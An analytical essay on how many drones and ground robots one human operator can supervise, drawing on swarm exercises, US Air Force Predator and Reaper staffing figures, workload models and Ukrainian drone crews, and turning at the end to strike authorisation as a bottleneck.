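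The workload scores are uncertain. The headset could not track eye movements, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload with an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. They expected visual work to be a major part of the job, so the scores could have missed moments when there was too much to look at. Stress probably inflated the scores, because it raises heart rate and breathing, which the software partly counted as physical effort. The scores are more useful for finding which events made the job harder than for judging how many more robots a commander could have handled.

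### The case for "yes"

Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots, though many people had worried that so many would overwhelm a single commander. In these shifts, some of which lasted more than three hours, the average workload score never rose above 52. Overload came in bursts of a few minutes at most. Adams argues that these bursts do not threaten safety the way sustained overload would, because the commander has time to recover.

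The result is also more impressive because the team worked under conditions that laboratory experiments rarely include. They worked seven days a week and averaged 13.5 hours a day at the site. The command room was often colder than the air outside. Buildings interrupted the vehicles' radio links, though Adams says a commercial operator would have better communications.

The case is stronger still because engineers can reduce all the causes of overload. Commanders struggled when they had to write new orders, choose vehicles by hand or work out why something had failed. Starting a prepared plan added little to the workload, even when it launched dozens of vehicles. A commander with a more reliable network and better software might therefore manage the same fleet more easily. Adams presents the exercise as a first step towards the data that regulators would need, not as "a final solution".

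In the experiments that put fan-out between four and twelve, operators mostly gave each vehicle its own instructions or made decisions about it individually. The exercise is convincing evidence that one person can direct dozens of real robots if most of them need no individual attention, so those figures are not a general limit.

It is less clear how many people could do the job. Both commanders had helped to develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. Adams and colleagues explain that they had to use team members because of cost, safety and the unfinished state of the technology. But these commanders knew much more than how to use the interface. When position data stopped arriving on 17 November, the commander restored it by changing a communication port, whereas a newly trained soldier might have had to wait for a technician.

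### Printed targets and revived drones

Printed square codes, similar to those that people scan with their phones, represented enemy fighters, bombs and sources of information. The organisers put up 1,901 of them around the town. When a drone's camera read a code, the software looked up what it stood for and showed the commander an icon, so the commanders did not have to identify real people or weapons from video.

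Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system required to recognise real objects would make more mistakes, which could add to the commander's workload. They expect that even a few live video feeds would also add to it. The team had tried video in earlier exercises but found it little use outdoors, because the images were poor and the network could carry only limited data.

Losses were also easier to deal with than in a war. A drone disabled by a simulated enemy flew itself home, and a team member could revive it for the next launch. Real losses might leave the commander with fewer vehicles to watch, but also fewer to finish the mission with. The commander also might not know whether a drone that had lost contact had crashed or only flown behind a building. The vehicles communicated through the team's own 4G (LTE) network, which failed several times even though no enemy was trying to disrupt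 it. Restarting the network meant restarting every vehicle.

Northrop Grumman's 174 vehicles mainly did reconnaissance. Errors in sensing and positioning kept its ground robots from entering buildings reliably, so the team took little part in the later phases, which involved raiding buildings and seizing ground. Nine orders can be enough to search a town, but an attack would need more if someone had to approve each use of a weapon.

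### The rest of the crew

The commander on the Raytheon team was the only person giving orders to the robots, but relied on many other people. These included safety spotters, people changing batteries, and a colleague elsewhere in the command post who ran the dispatcher, the software that passed orders to the vehicles. Another team member told the commander which plans to start and which buildings to inspect. The researcher measuring the commander's workload also helped by relaying radio messages.

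Adams and colleagues do not say how many people this took, but Taranta and colleagues give numbers for Northrop Grumman. Its commander decided what the fleet should do, and the operator turned those decisions into orders. A "health engineer" monitored the network and dealt with faulty robots, while a field operations officer organised launches and recoveries. Taranta and colleagues say the work was divided according to how much responsibility one person could handle without overload. Eight or nine field staff and a visiting network engineer brought the total to 13 or 14.

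The operator ratio of 174 robots per person therefore becomes 12 or 13 robots per crew member. The staffing ratio is still very low, at about 0.08 people per robot. But that figure includes all 174 robots as if they were in action throughout, and it covers a mission of at most three and a half hours with no relief crew.

Some of this work, such as changing batteries, grows with the fleet. The Raytheon team's drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes. Keeping 80 drones in the air with 15-minute batteries would take 320 battery changes an hour. If each change took two minutes, that would be full-time work for almost 11 people, no matter how few orders the commander gave.

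Taranta and colleagues expect to need fewer field staff as the technology improves. During the exercise, they tested a trailer that stored, charged, launched and recovered drones automatically. The trailer completed the full cycle, but with only two landing pads it was better suited to keeping a few drones flying than to launching a large fleet at once.

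## Support crews and round-the-clock shifts

If most of a unit's people do support work, letting each operator direct more drones will hardly change the size of the unit. This would explain why armed forces still need so many people for every drone in the air, but it might not explain why each pilot flies only one aircraft.

### Work that grows with the number of drones

Much of the support work depends on how many flights a unit makes. Every flight needs a take-off, a landing and fuel or fresh batteries, and an armed drone must be rearmed after it uses its weapons. According to AFCENT, the US Air Force's command for the Middle East, the Predator needed a separate crew near the runway because the satellite link delayed the distant crew's commands. The deployed pilots used a direct radio link for take-off and landing.

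Repair work depends more on hours flown, since an aircraft that needs no steering still wears out. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings, who worked on several of the fan-out studies, warned that robots will break. She said businesses saw automation as a way to cut costs but were not considering that the machines would need maintenance.

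Analysts also have to study the pictures from the drones' cameras. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a July 2012 report by a panel of Pentagon advisers, found that the growing amount of data from the Predator had raised the number of analysts needed by 30%. Only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot.

More than 30 Air Force career fields support Predator and Reaper flights, according to Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* (2016). Before a mission, intelligence staff brief the crew on the terrain and the armed groups in the area, and forecasters check whether the weather is safe. This planning grows more slowly than the number of drones when several fly over the same town, because they can share one forecast, but drones over different countries each need their own.

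Automation can also reduce support work, but the automation that does this does not always help an operator supervise more drones. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports that newer Reapers take off and land automatically under satellite control, so the Air Force needs fewer people for takeoff and landing. A Reaper crew could benefit from this while still controlling only one aircraft.

### The people behind one orbit

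An orbit, which the Air Force calls a combat air patrol, is one aircraft position that the service keeps filled around the clock by rotating aircraft and crews. According to Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*, an orbit generally takes three aircraft in the region and a fourth at home for training.

The Defense Science Board's 2012 report included a chart of the people needed for one Predator orbit. According to Time, 76 people maintained the aircraft and 52 studied what the sensors collected, while pilots and sensor operators made up less than 15% of the total. Defense Media Network gives the Air Force's estimate of the total as about 168. Together these figures give the following breakdown:

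| Work | People per Predator orbit | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 76 | 45% |
| Studying video and other data | 52 | 31% |
| Flying the aircraft and operating its sensors | at most 25 | under 15% |
| Everything else | at least 15 | about 9% or more |

The Defense Science Board thought the Air Force could have managed with fewer people. The service had rushed aircraft still in development into war before designers had worked out which tasks a computer could take over. Troops then used the aircraft in ways nobody had planned for, and when the automation was inadequate, the military usually added people.

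Figures for other aircraft are similar or higher. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 people for a Predator or Reaper orbit. It also quotes an Air Force spokesman who put the Global Hawk, an unarmed high-altitude surveillance aircraft, at about 260 people, including about 160 imagery analysts. Time counts only 96 people studying the Global Hawk's data, so the sources evidently classify the jobs differently or describe different years.

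The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for 24 hours* (2015) is more detailed, though it gives no source for its numbers. Its figures add up to 212 people, of whom 77 do maintenance, 39 are in leadership posts, 30 work on video and 12 work on signals intelligence. Another 16 deal with weapons and tactics, and ten coordinate missions. Only 28, or 13%, are pilots or sensor operators.

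All these figures are at least several years old, and the Air Force retired the Predator in 2018. A unit set up today might need fewer analysts, because software has become much better at recognising objects in video. Pilots and sensor operators would then make up a larger share of the staff, which would slightly strengthen the case for giving each crew more aircraft.

### Filling a seat for a whole week

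A week has 168 hours. If one person spends 30 hours a week at the controls after leave, training and other duties, filling one seat around the clock takes 168/30 = 5.6 people, and a two-person crew takes 11.2. A Predator orbit has 168 people in total.

Norton (2016), in *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, a study for the Pentagon, reports that the Air Force assigned ten pilots and ten sensor operators to each Predator or Reaper orbit, which keeps one aircraft in the air around the clock. Each person therefore averages 16.8 hours a week in the seat. This staffing level allows for leave, days off, administrative duties and professional education. Norton suggests thinking of all 20 people as one aircrew. By comparison, an AC-130H gunship carries a crew of 14 but spends much less time in the air.

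The Air Force allows for ten people per seat, but in June 2020 GAO reported that the service had been short of its authorised number of drone crew members since the 2016 fiscal year. The shortage of pilots was 332, or 20%, according to Shephard Media's *USAF RPA training falls short*. If a seat has eight people instead of ten, each must spend 21 hours a week in it, a quarter more than planned.

Training also takes up pilots. GAO found that the Air Force had based its number of instructor posts on a 49-day course, although the course had grown to 83 days. The training unit could not fill even those posts, so officials temporarily shortened the training.

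Crews had also been in combat continuously since 2007. In 2017 the Air Force approved a policy under which a unit would either fight or train, but not both at once, and planned to apply it fully by 2024. If the policy kept every unit out of combat for a quarter of its time and nothing else changed, the Air Force would need a third more crews to keep the same number of orbits going.

Shifts multiply the support staff too. If the posts of the 52 people who study a Predator's data run day and night, only five to nine of them are on duty at any moment, depending on whether a post takes ten people or 5.6. By the same arithmetic, Northrop Grumman's robots at Fort Campbell, which 13 or 14 people ran, would need between 73 and 140 people to run around the clock.

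### What more drones per operator would save

The 20 crew members in Norton's figures are about 12% of the 168 people in a Predator orbit. If each crew could control twice as many aircraft, an orbit would need only ten crew members, but the other 148 people would still have the same work. The table shows what happens as the operator ratio rises.

| Operator ratio | Crew members per orbit | Total people per orbit | Saving |
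|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 | 168 | none |
| Doubled | 10 | 158 | 6% |
| Four times as high | 5 | 153 | 9% |
| Ten times as high | 2 | 150 | 11% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 148 | 12% |

Half of the possible saving comes from the first doubling. In general, if p is the crew's share of all staff and the operator ratio becomes m times as high, then:

share of staff saved = p × (1 − 1/m)

As m grows, the saving approaches p but never exceeds it. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a program can save no more time than that part originally took.

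The true limit may be even lower. In the Guardian's breakdown, eight of the 28 pilots and sensor operators are probably the take-off and landing crew, who would still have as many take-offs and landings to handle. The other 20 are only 9% of the total of 212.

Having each pilot fly several aircraft would greatly reduce the number of pilots but barely change the total number of people needed. Deptula (2009), in *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047*, presented a scheme in which one pilot could fly up to four aircraft. Fifty Reaper orbits would then need 250 pilots instead of 570, a manpower saving of 56% according to the briefing. But at 168 people per orbit, fifty orbits need 8,400 people, so removing 320 pilots would reduce the total by less than 4%. Those 320 people would be enough to staff fewer than two additional orbits.

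Demand for more orbits easily outweighed savings of this size. The number of Predator and Reaper orbits rose from five in 2004 to 38 in 2009, according to Deptula, and Clausen gives 60 for 2016. At 168 people each, the 22 orbits added after 2009 would need almost 3,700 people. According to *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, remotely piloted aircraft need fewer people per flying hour than crewed reconnaissance aircraft, but commanders wanted so many of them that total personnel did not fall.

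A force that wanted to staff an orbit with fewer people would do better to start with the analysts and mechanics. If software let each analyst handle twice as much data, an orbit would need 26 fewer people, or 15%. That is a larger reduction than the Air Force would get if a single crew could fly every Predator in the world. The Defense Science Board recommended automation in both areas, including aircraft that monitor their own condition to reduce maintenance.

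The board also warned against what it called the "Substitution Myth", the belief that a machine can take over a person's job without changing anything else. Automation changes the remaining jobs and can create new ones. For example, Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's Nemesis drone brigade says in Mukhina's article on Ukrainian automation that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots causes technical problems and requires more people.

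### Who does what in a Ukrainian attack-drone crew

An orbit is an unusually large operation, so it helps to check the argument against a smaller one, such as flying the FPV (first-person view) attack drones that Ukrainian units use heavily. A pilot steers these small aircraft by hand while watching the view from the drone's camera through goggles. The drones need no runway or satellite link, but RSI Europe, which makes drones and trains crews, says that "one FPV drone equals one full team".

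RSI Europe describes a basic team of three people. The pilot flies the drone but doesn't need to follow the wider battle. The navigator, usually the most experienced member, watches the video on a separate screen, receives targets from headquarters and tells the pilot where to go. The navigator may also have video from a reconnaissance drone and can guide the pilot to a target the pilot never sees. An explosives engineer mounts the charge and checks the drone, often out in the open, which can make this the most dangerous job.

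Some teams need a fourth person to fly a relay drone that carries the radio signal, and a team that moves around needs a driver. Finding targets takes at least one reconnaissance team of two or three more people. If one pilot flew three attack drones in the same area at once, the work would change roughly as follows:

| Role | What would happen with one pilot for three drones |
|---|---|
| Pilot | One person instead of three |
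| Navigator | Perhaps one, but only if the drones reach their targets at different times |
| Explosives engineer | As many drones to arm as before |
| Relay pilot | One may be enough if the relay can carry all three signals |
| Driver | One may be enough if the drones launch from the same place |
| Reconnaissance team | One may be enough if the targets are close together |

Three basic teams have nine people. Replacing their three pilots with one leaves seven, a saving of 22%. If one pilot could control any number of drones, the saving would approach a third, well above the Predator's 12%. Sharing navigators or drivers could save more, but those savings would come from the teams working in one place rather than from one pilot handling several drones.

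Other sources describe these teams somewhat differently. In Kyiv Post's *World’s Best Combat Drone Pilots*, a drone section commander describes the basic team as a pilot, a spotter and a technician. The Unmanned Systems Forces' job advertisement *FPV Crew Assistant Operator* lists planning routes, maintaining the drones and talking to radar officers as duties. The Ukrainian Ground Forces' *FPV Drone Operator/Technician* advertises for one person to fly the drones and repair them. Even if that person no longer had to fly, the unit would still need a technician, so it would be too optimistic to assume that every pilot's post could be cut.

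RSI Europe says that a smaller team is possible in theory, but that it works more slowly and is much more likely to make mistakes. The company sells training for whole teams, so it has an interest in this view. The Defense Science Board was more optimistic in 2012. It noted that two people often operated a soldier's small drone, one to fly it and one to watch the video, and argued that existing software could replace them with one part-time operator in charge of several drones.

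The time it takes to arm drones may limit a team before the pilot's ability to control them does. An FPV drone is destroyed when it hits its target, so each attack needs a new one. If a flight takes ten minutes and an engineer also needs ten minutes to prepare a drone, one engineer can keep one pilot busy. A pilot who could fly three drones at once would need three engineers, or would spend most of the time waiting. The team also needs new supplies of drones. StrategyPage's *Drone Operators and Losses*, an unsigned article from March 2025, says that a team can use dozens of drones on a busy day and that resupply is the most dangerous job.

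Pilots have more to gain from controlling several drones at once when the drones are heavy bombers. Mukhina reports that targets may be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, a flight of more than 25 minutes each way. In Lasar's Group, a unit that assigns up to five bombers to one pilot, the pilot connects to each drone for only a few minutes to line up the strike, and software follows the route the rest of the time. But someone still has to load all five bombers and prepare them for the next raid. If each bomber had a pilot and two other crew members, sharing one pilot among five bombers would reduce the total by 27%, from 15 people to 11.

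Pilots also seem to be a larger share of Ukraine's drone force as a whole. Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* estimates that about 80,000 people take part in the country's drone effort, including 25,000 to 40,000 combat pilots, or 31% to 50% of the total. The newspaper calls its figures imprecise, and many of these pilots probably also do other jobs. Still, a country short of soldiers has much more to gain from a higher operator ratio when a third of its drone personnel are pilots than when an eighth are. This may be one reason some Ukrainian units have gone further than the US Air Force.

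### The safe human-robot ratio

*Gnirut* (2018) cites a 2010 complaint by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that research on human-robot interaction had often ignored safety and assumed that fewer people per robot was better. Murphy and Burke looked for a safe human-robot ratio, the number of people per robot that best protects the team, bystanders and the robots while still getting the work done efficiently. To find it, they examined what each person on the team has to watch. Two jobs can safely be combined only if one person can watch everything that both require.

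In an FPV team, somebody else has to watch the map and the reconnaissance video while the pilot looks through goggles. The pilot might have time for both jobs but cannot look in both places at once.

Experiments can hide the need for support crews. In the search-and-rescue trials reported in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), operators directed teams of three or four robots around an obstacle course. Safety operators were also on the course, but a count of one person for four robots leaves them out. One operator said of protecting the robots, "I can offload that worry to them." Without the safety operators, that operator would have had one more thing to watch and might have managed fewer robots.

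*Gnirut* reports that recommendations, and in some cases regulations, typically call for two to five people per robot in work where safety or security is especially important. It argues that this is becoming outdated because robots have become so much more independent that one person for every five robots will soon be enough for all kinds of tasks, without any loss of safety.

The exercise at Fort Campbell partly supports this objection, since Northrop Grumman's entire crew was far smaller than its fleet. But a ratio that is safe for cheap, unarmed robots on an army base may not be safe for a missile-carrying aircraft over a real town. Murphy and Burke's method accounts for this difference because its result depends on the system and the task. It also allows smaller crews as robots improve, provided somebody checks what the remaining people still need to see.

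Fincannon, Jentsch and colleagues (2013) give similar advice in *Best Practices In Human Operation Of Robotic/Unmanned Vehicles*, based on a review of research on the ratio of operators to vehicles. They recommend starting with a team of able operators who have separate roles, and adding vehicles when these bring new capabilities and reliable autonomy. A unit following this advice might add a second drone to gain a different sensor, but not simply because the operator had time to spare.

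### Why one pilot still flies one aircraft

Support staff and shifts explain much of the largest estimate of the gap. Comparing a hundred robots per person with 168 people per aircraft makes the experiment look 16,800 times as efficient. Counting only the people at the controls reduces the difference to a factor of 200, which support staff cannot explain because neither count includes them.

If one crew took over four Reapers that had each had their own crew, the mechanics would still have four aircraft to repair and the analysts would have the same video to study. A seat that takes ten people to staff around the clock would also still take ten if each of them flew four aircraft instead of one.

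Support work can still indirectly limit how many drones each operator controls. If a team can prepare only one drone at a time, its pilot has only one to fly. This may well happen in small FPV teams, but it can hardly explain the ratio in the US Air Force, which was keeping 60 drone orbits going at once in 2016.

The Air Force was short of trained crews more than of people in general. In 2020 it lacked 332 pilots, about as many as the 2009 plan had promised to save (320). This shortage gave it a strong reason to assign each pilot more aircraft, although the small total saving might also have made it less willing to risk expensive aircraft that way. It had already tried giving pilots more aircraft, but in 2020 each Reaper still had its own pilot and sensor operator.

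## Why spare attention in quiet flight does not reduce crews

The pilot has little to do for long stretches of a surveillance flight. The aircraft follows a programmed route, or circles a building while the sensor operator films it. The US Air Force therefore tried giving one pilot several Predators, which should have eased its shortage of pilots. But a quiet flight can soon require the pilot's full attention, and a pilot with four aircraft cannot give full attention to two of them at once.

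### Average and peak workload

Average workload is the share of an operator's time that the vehicles take up over a whole shift, while peak workload is the attention they need at the busiest moments. A force that can't risk neglecting an aircraft at those moments has to staff for the peak, even if that leaves its operators with little to do for much of the day.

Suppose that four aircraft each need full attention 10% of the time and hardly any otherwise. On average they take up 40% of one pilot's time, so one pilot looks like plenty. But if n aircraft each need full attention for a share p of the time, independently of each other, the chance that two or more need it at once is:

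1 − (1 − p)^n − n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

The formula finds the chance that two or more aircraft need attention at once by subtracting from 1 the chance that none does and the chance that exactly one does. For four aircraft it gives 1 − 0.656 − 0.292 = 0.052, or about 5%. It assumes that the aircraft get busy independently, so the result is quite different if all four support the same battle and get busy together.

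| Aircraft needing full attention | Independent needs | Same battle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% of the time | 90% of the time |
| One | 29.2% | never |
| Two | 4.9% | never |
| Three or four | 0.4% | 10% (all four) |

Over 24 hours, one pilot would have too much to do for about 75 minutes if the aircraft needed attention independently, and for 144 minutes if they were in the same battle. A second pilot would cut the 75 minutes to about five, but in the shared battle two aircraft would still go without attention for the full 144 minutes. The average workload is the same in both cases, so a commander can't use it to decide how many pilots to have ready. The wait time in Cummings and Mitchell's formula is also an average, so it has a similar weakness.

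### Four Predators and one pilot

The first tests took place over southern Nevada in September 2005, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. Testers flew two Predators at a time for two days, then four at a time for another two days. The system was meant to let one pilot attack a target with one aircraft while the other three waited nearby. Each aircraft kept its own sensor operator.

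Dumboski (2006) reports in *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* that the new control system became operational in March 2006 and flew its first mission supporting the war in Iraq. Pilots learned to use it while flying real missions. By July they had worked up to three aircraft, and their squadron expected them to reach four by January 2007.

One pilot and four sensor operators for four aircraft is a ratio of 0.8 aircraft per operator, compared with 0.5 for ordinary two-person crews. Even when everything went well, the unit still needed five people at the controls instead of eight.

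The system does not seem to have spread far. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expanding Creech UAV Capabilities* mentions a single console, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, that let one pilot handle four Predators. In May 2009 the Air Force's chief of staff, Norton Schwartz, said that the service flew each Predator with one crew from one ground station. He called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating", according to SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants” Is U.S.A.F* (2009). Two months later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Persistence-Plus Cockpit* reported that Creech was still testing control of several aircraft by one pilot.

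The Air Force still planned to staff fifty orbits with fewer than half the pilots, starting in 2012. In a briefing by Mathewson (2009), each control station handles two orbits and one aircraft in transit, with some capacity left for surges, so planners were already keeping some attention in reserve. But a manager at General Atomics, which makes the Predator and the Reaper, later told Jane's that the company's earlier multi-aircraft system "was not adopted" (Host, 2019).

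### What overloads a pilot with several aircraft

An official explanation for the decline is hard to find. The best evidence that peaks in workload contributed to it comes from McGrogan and Schneider's 2011 thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*. They consulted ten experienced Predator pilots, some of whom were proficient on the prototype station for controlling several aircraft. The pilots agreed that they had enough spare time during transit and routine surveillance to control more than one aircraft. But a strike, an emergency or a moving target took up all their attention even with a single aircraft, and moving targets mostly appeared without warning.

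Routine surveillance can become a chase if a vehicle drives out of a compound the crew is watching. The pilot then switches from setting waypoints with a trackball to flying with a stick and throttle, although the aircraft responds a couple of seconds late. More people also want to talk to the crew.

McGrogan and Schneider built a computer model of this work from task times and difficulties that they had checked with the pilots. The model scores each task's demands on abilities such as sight, thought and hand movement, and adds to the score when simultaneous tasks compete. A score above 60 counts as overload. In the model, a pilot continuously tracking targets with one aircraft is overloaded about a tenth of the time. The table shows how much of a shift of roughly three to four hours was spent in overload.

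| Aircraft per pilot | Routine surveillance only | With one chase of about 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.6% |
| 2 | about 0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 21.5% | 29.3% |

Overload rose much faster than the number of aircraft because tasks began to overlap. Two tasks that each scored below 20 could score 57 or 70 together. Communication caused the highest peaks. In a comparison with four aircraft, removing all radio calls and chat messages lowered the average score by only 23 points but the maximum by 622.

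Two emergencies or chases at once were unmanageable even with two aircraft. When one aircraft had an emergency while the other was tracking a target, the score never dropped below the overload threshold. McGrogan and Schneider concluded that the pilot would have to choose between failing a mission and perhaps losing an aircraft. They also reported that early plans for multi-aircraft control implicitly excluded strikes, although attacking with one aircraft while three others waited had been a selling point in 2005.

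The model probably exaggerates overload, because the simulated pilot starts every task as soon as it arrives, while a real pilot would leave a routine message until later. But the model also omits the planning and checking that pilots do when they appear idle, which take longer with more aircraft. McGrogan and Schneider could validate the model only for one aircraft, so the other rows of the table are extrapolations.

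The results clearly explain why the Air Force would not want one pilot to control four armed Predators, but they explain less well why it went back to one. McGrogan and Schneider thought a pilot could manage two, even with a short chase, if he or she could postpone or delegate some tasks. If each of two aircraft had one independent half-hour chase in a three-hour shift, the chases would overlap for about five minutes on average. An air force might not accept even that while its aircraft are protecting troops. But peaks in workload alone don't rule out two aircraft per pilot, especially if the aircraft are watching different places.

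### What the Reaper trials changed

In August 2019 General Atomics demonstrated a new controller with two versions of the Reaper. Host reports that it allows one pilot to control several aircraft in transit and on routine surveillance. The company's product page, GA-ASI's *Multi-Mission Controller (MMC)*, says that an aircraft needed for a strike or a chase can be handed quickly to a dedicated crew. The design therefore saves pilots during quiet flight but still relies on other crews when the workload is highest.

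The Air Force's special operations command went further on 6 December 2023, when one pilot and one sensor operator flew three Reapers for about 30 minutes. That is an operator ratio of 1.5, nearly twice that of the four-Predator system, because the three aircraft shared a sensor operator. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the crew changed where the aircraft circled, made them climb and descend, and operated their sensors as on a typical surveillance mission. Ordinary ground stations handled take-off and landing.

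The shared sensor operator is an advance, but the trial tested only quiet flight. Testing peak workload would have required two of the aircraft to start following different vehicles in the same minute. In *Understanding AFSOC's Adaptive Airborne Enterprise*, an official account of the demonstrations, Givens still calls one crew per aircraft the "status quo" for the Reaper.

### Reserve crews, pools and transit pilots

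A reserve pilot can take over an aircraft when it gets busy. The prototype Predator station had a second pilot's seat for this purpose. Having one pilot fly four aircraft would cut the number of pilots by three-quarters, but adding one reserve pilot reduces that saving to half. If all four aircraft support the same battle, they can all get busy at once, so they need three reserve pilots and the saving disappears.

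The reserve pilot also arrives without situation awareness. In a normal change of pilots, the new pilot spends about nine minutes being briefed and taking control and another eight checking the aircraft's systems. The outgoing pilot spends about seven minutes handing over. A sudden chase leaves no time for this. McGrogan and Schneider expected that a reserve pilot could keep the aircraft flying but would not know the details of the mission, the airspace or the friendly units nearby.

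Shift changes also take up more of a pilot's time when there are several aircraft to hand over. Taking over four aircraft one after another would take 68 minutes of a shift that lasts two and a half to three hours. In one of the simulated four-aircraft shifts, changing pilots took 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a single aircraft. Pilots could save time by briefing each other once for several aircraft in the same area, but those aircraft are also the most likely to need attention at the same time.

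In a separate simulation, McGrogan and Schneider gave each aircraft its own pilot during demanding missions and let one pilot control several aircraft only in quiet flight. Allowing two aircraft per pilot in quiet flight reduced the number of pilots by 45%, three by 60% and four by 67%. These are best cases because the simulation set no limit on workload. The second aircraft accounts for two-thirds of the largest reduction, while adding the third and fourth increases overload much more than it reduces the number of pilots.

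Pooling lets any free pilot take any aircraft that needs help. Suppose four pilots look after 16 aircraft, each of which independently needs a pilot's full attention 10% of the time. If each pilot has a fixed group of four, at least one pilot has two or more busy aircraft 19% of the time. If the pilots pool all 16, there are too few pilots only when five or more aircraft are busy at once, which happens 1.7% of the time.

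Pooling pilots can help even when aircraft get busy together, if the pool covers several battles. Suppose the 16 aircraft support four separate battles, each active 10% of the time, and all four pilots can move to whichever battle is active. They run short only when at least two battles coincide, about 5% of the time, while fixed groups run short 34% of the time. These figures assume that quiet aircraft need no pilot and that changing pilots takes no time. In practice, every move gives an aircraft to a pilot who hasn't been following its mission.

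The safest way to reduce the number of pilots is to share them between aircraft only in transit, when they have little to remember about the situation. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* predicted that this and related changes would reduce the operators needed for transit by up to 40%. By Mathewson's figures, fifty orbits without sharing need 570 pilots, 70 of them for transit, so a 40% cut in transit pilots would save 28, or about 5% of the total. Each flight might also need an extra handover when the aircraft arrives and another when it leaves.

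Planners can sometimes prevent peaks from coinciding. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, consider self-driving vehicles that need a remote driver at roundabouts. If the vehicles control their own speed, a planner can space them so that no two reach a roundabout together. If traffic can upset the spacing, they have to go through the city one at a time or stop and wait until the operator is free.

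The Ukrainian unit that uses one pilot for five bombers can predict when the pilot will be busiest. Each bomber needs the pilot only at the target, so the unit can stagger the launches. A Reaper crew watching a house can't control when the occupants leave, although a spare aircraft can circle until a pilot is available.

### Better results with time to spare

Spare attention may be useful even when nothing urgent happens. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010), in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, simulated an operator managing robots whose performance rises while they receive attention and falls while they don't. An operator with as many robots as the fan-out formula allows can return to each one only when its performance has fallen to the minimum. With fewer robots, the operator can return sooner and keep them working at a higher level. Total output was highest when about half of the operator's capacity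 was spare, so if fan-out is ten, five robots would achieve more than ten robots would.

The figure of one half depends heavily on the model. With the settings Whetten and colleagues chose, a robot whose operator is fully loaded never gets above a tenth of its best performance, so extra attention is bound to help a lot. They acknowledge that the best amount of spare capacity depends on such assumptions. A drone that circles just as well without attention would gain much less.

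In another experiment, 48 people searched for simulated bombs and mines, either alone or in pairs that shared robots. Each member of a pair controlled at least 35% fewer robots than a person working alone. In the harder version, with 14 robots, pair members answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and felt less mental strain than people working alone. This suggests that sharing vehicles gives operators time to deal with the messages that overloaded pilots in the Predator model.

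The second person added little to the search. Pairs in the harder version found an average of 30.5 mines, compared with 28 for people working alone. Whetten and colleagues think the easy mines ran out, so the pairs had no good use for their extra capacity. Pairs found more mines when one member concentrated on the mine-clearing robots, so a fixed division of labour may sometimes work better than having everyone share every task.

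### Which peaks automation can absorb

Software can handle busy moments as well as quiet ones, and it already handles some, such as the Reaper's take-offs and landings. In July 2023, student crews in New Mexico launched, flew and landed two Reapers at a distant base entirely by satellite, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At Fort Campbell, drones mostly cleared their own traffic jams and handed over their tasks when their batteries ran low.

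In all these cases engineers could specify the right result in advance. The aircraft should stop on the runway, avoid the other drone or return before its battery runs out. The right result is harder to specify in a chase. Software can keep a camera on a moving car, but if two passengers get out and walk in different directions, someone has to decide which one to follow. Someone may also have to decide whether to continue the mission after an unfamiliar fault. A strike requires a person to judge the target, and the approvals take more time.

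Communication falls in between. In 2011, McGrogan and Schneider saw no obvious technical solution to it. Language models can now sort and summarise chat messages, which should help pilots catch up faster. But soldiers under fire will still want to talk to someone who understands what is happening and can decide what the aircraft does next.

Shortening the periods when aircraft need a pilot's full attention doesn't always reduce the crew. Automation might halve those periods for each of four aircraft, from 10% of the time to 5%. If the periods are independent, two or more aircraft then need full attention at once 1.4% of the time instead of 5.2%, and one pilot with occasional help might be enough. If the four aircraft support the same battle, they all need full attention together, so they still need four pilots during that time, even though it is half as long.

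Automation can even make peaks in workload harder to handle. Nickerson and Skiena point out that a machine designed to relieve an overloaded operator may take control just when human judgement is most needed. If the machine instead returns control in difficult situations, the operator may have been attending to three other aircraft and must first work out what is going on.

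## Strike authorisation as a bottleneck

A strike takes up a drone pilot's full attention. Before the pilot can attack, other people usually have to check the target and a commander has to approve the strike. If they can handle only a few targets an hour, giving each pilot more armed drones adds few strikes.

### From sighting to damage assessment

US forces plan some strikes in advance, such as a strike on a bridge. For targets that appear unexpectedly, they use a faster procedure called dynamic targeting, which is more likely to interrupt a surveillance flight. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides dynamic targeting into six steps. The table shows who typically does each step, though this varies with the operation.

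| Step | Work | Who does it | What can overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect a possible target | Drone crew or other sensor crew | Fix, if an armed drone makes the discovery |
| Fix | Confirm what it is and exactly where, and estimate how long it will stay exposed | Sensor crews and analysts | Find |
| Track | Keep it in view and watch for civilians | Drone crew | All the later steps |
| Target | Check restrictions, estimate harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval | Operations staff, planners, legal adviser and commander | Fix and track |
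| Engage | Confirm that the target is hostile, pass on the order and release the weapon | Operations staff and drone crew | Track |
| Assess | Find out what the weapon hit and whether to attack again | Drone crew and analysts | Track |

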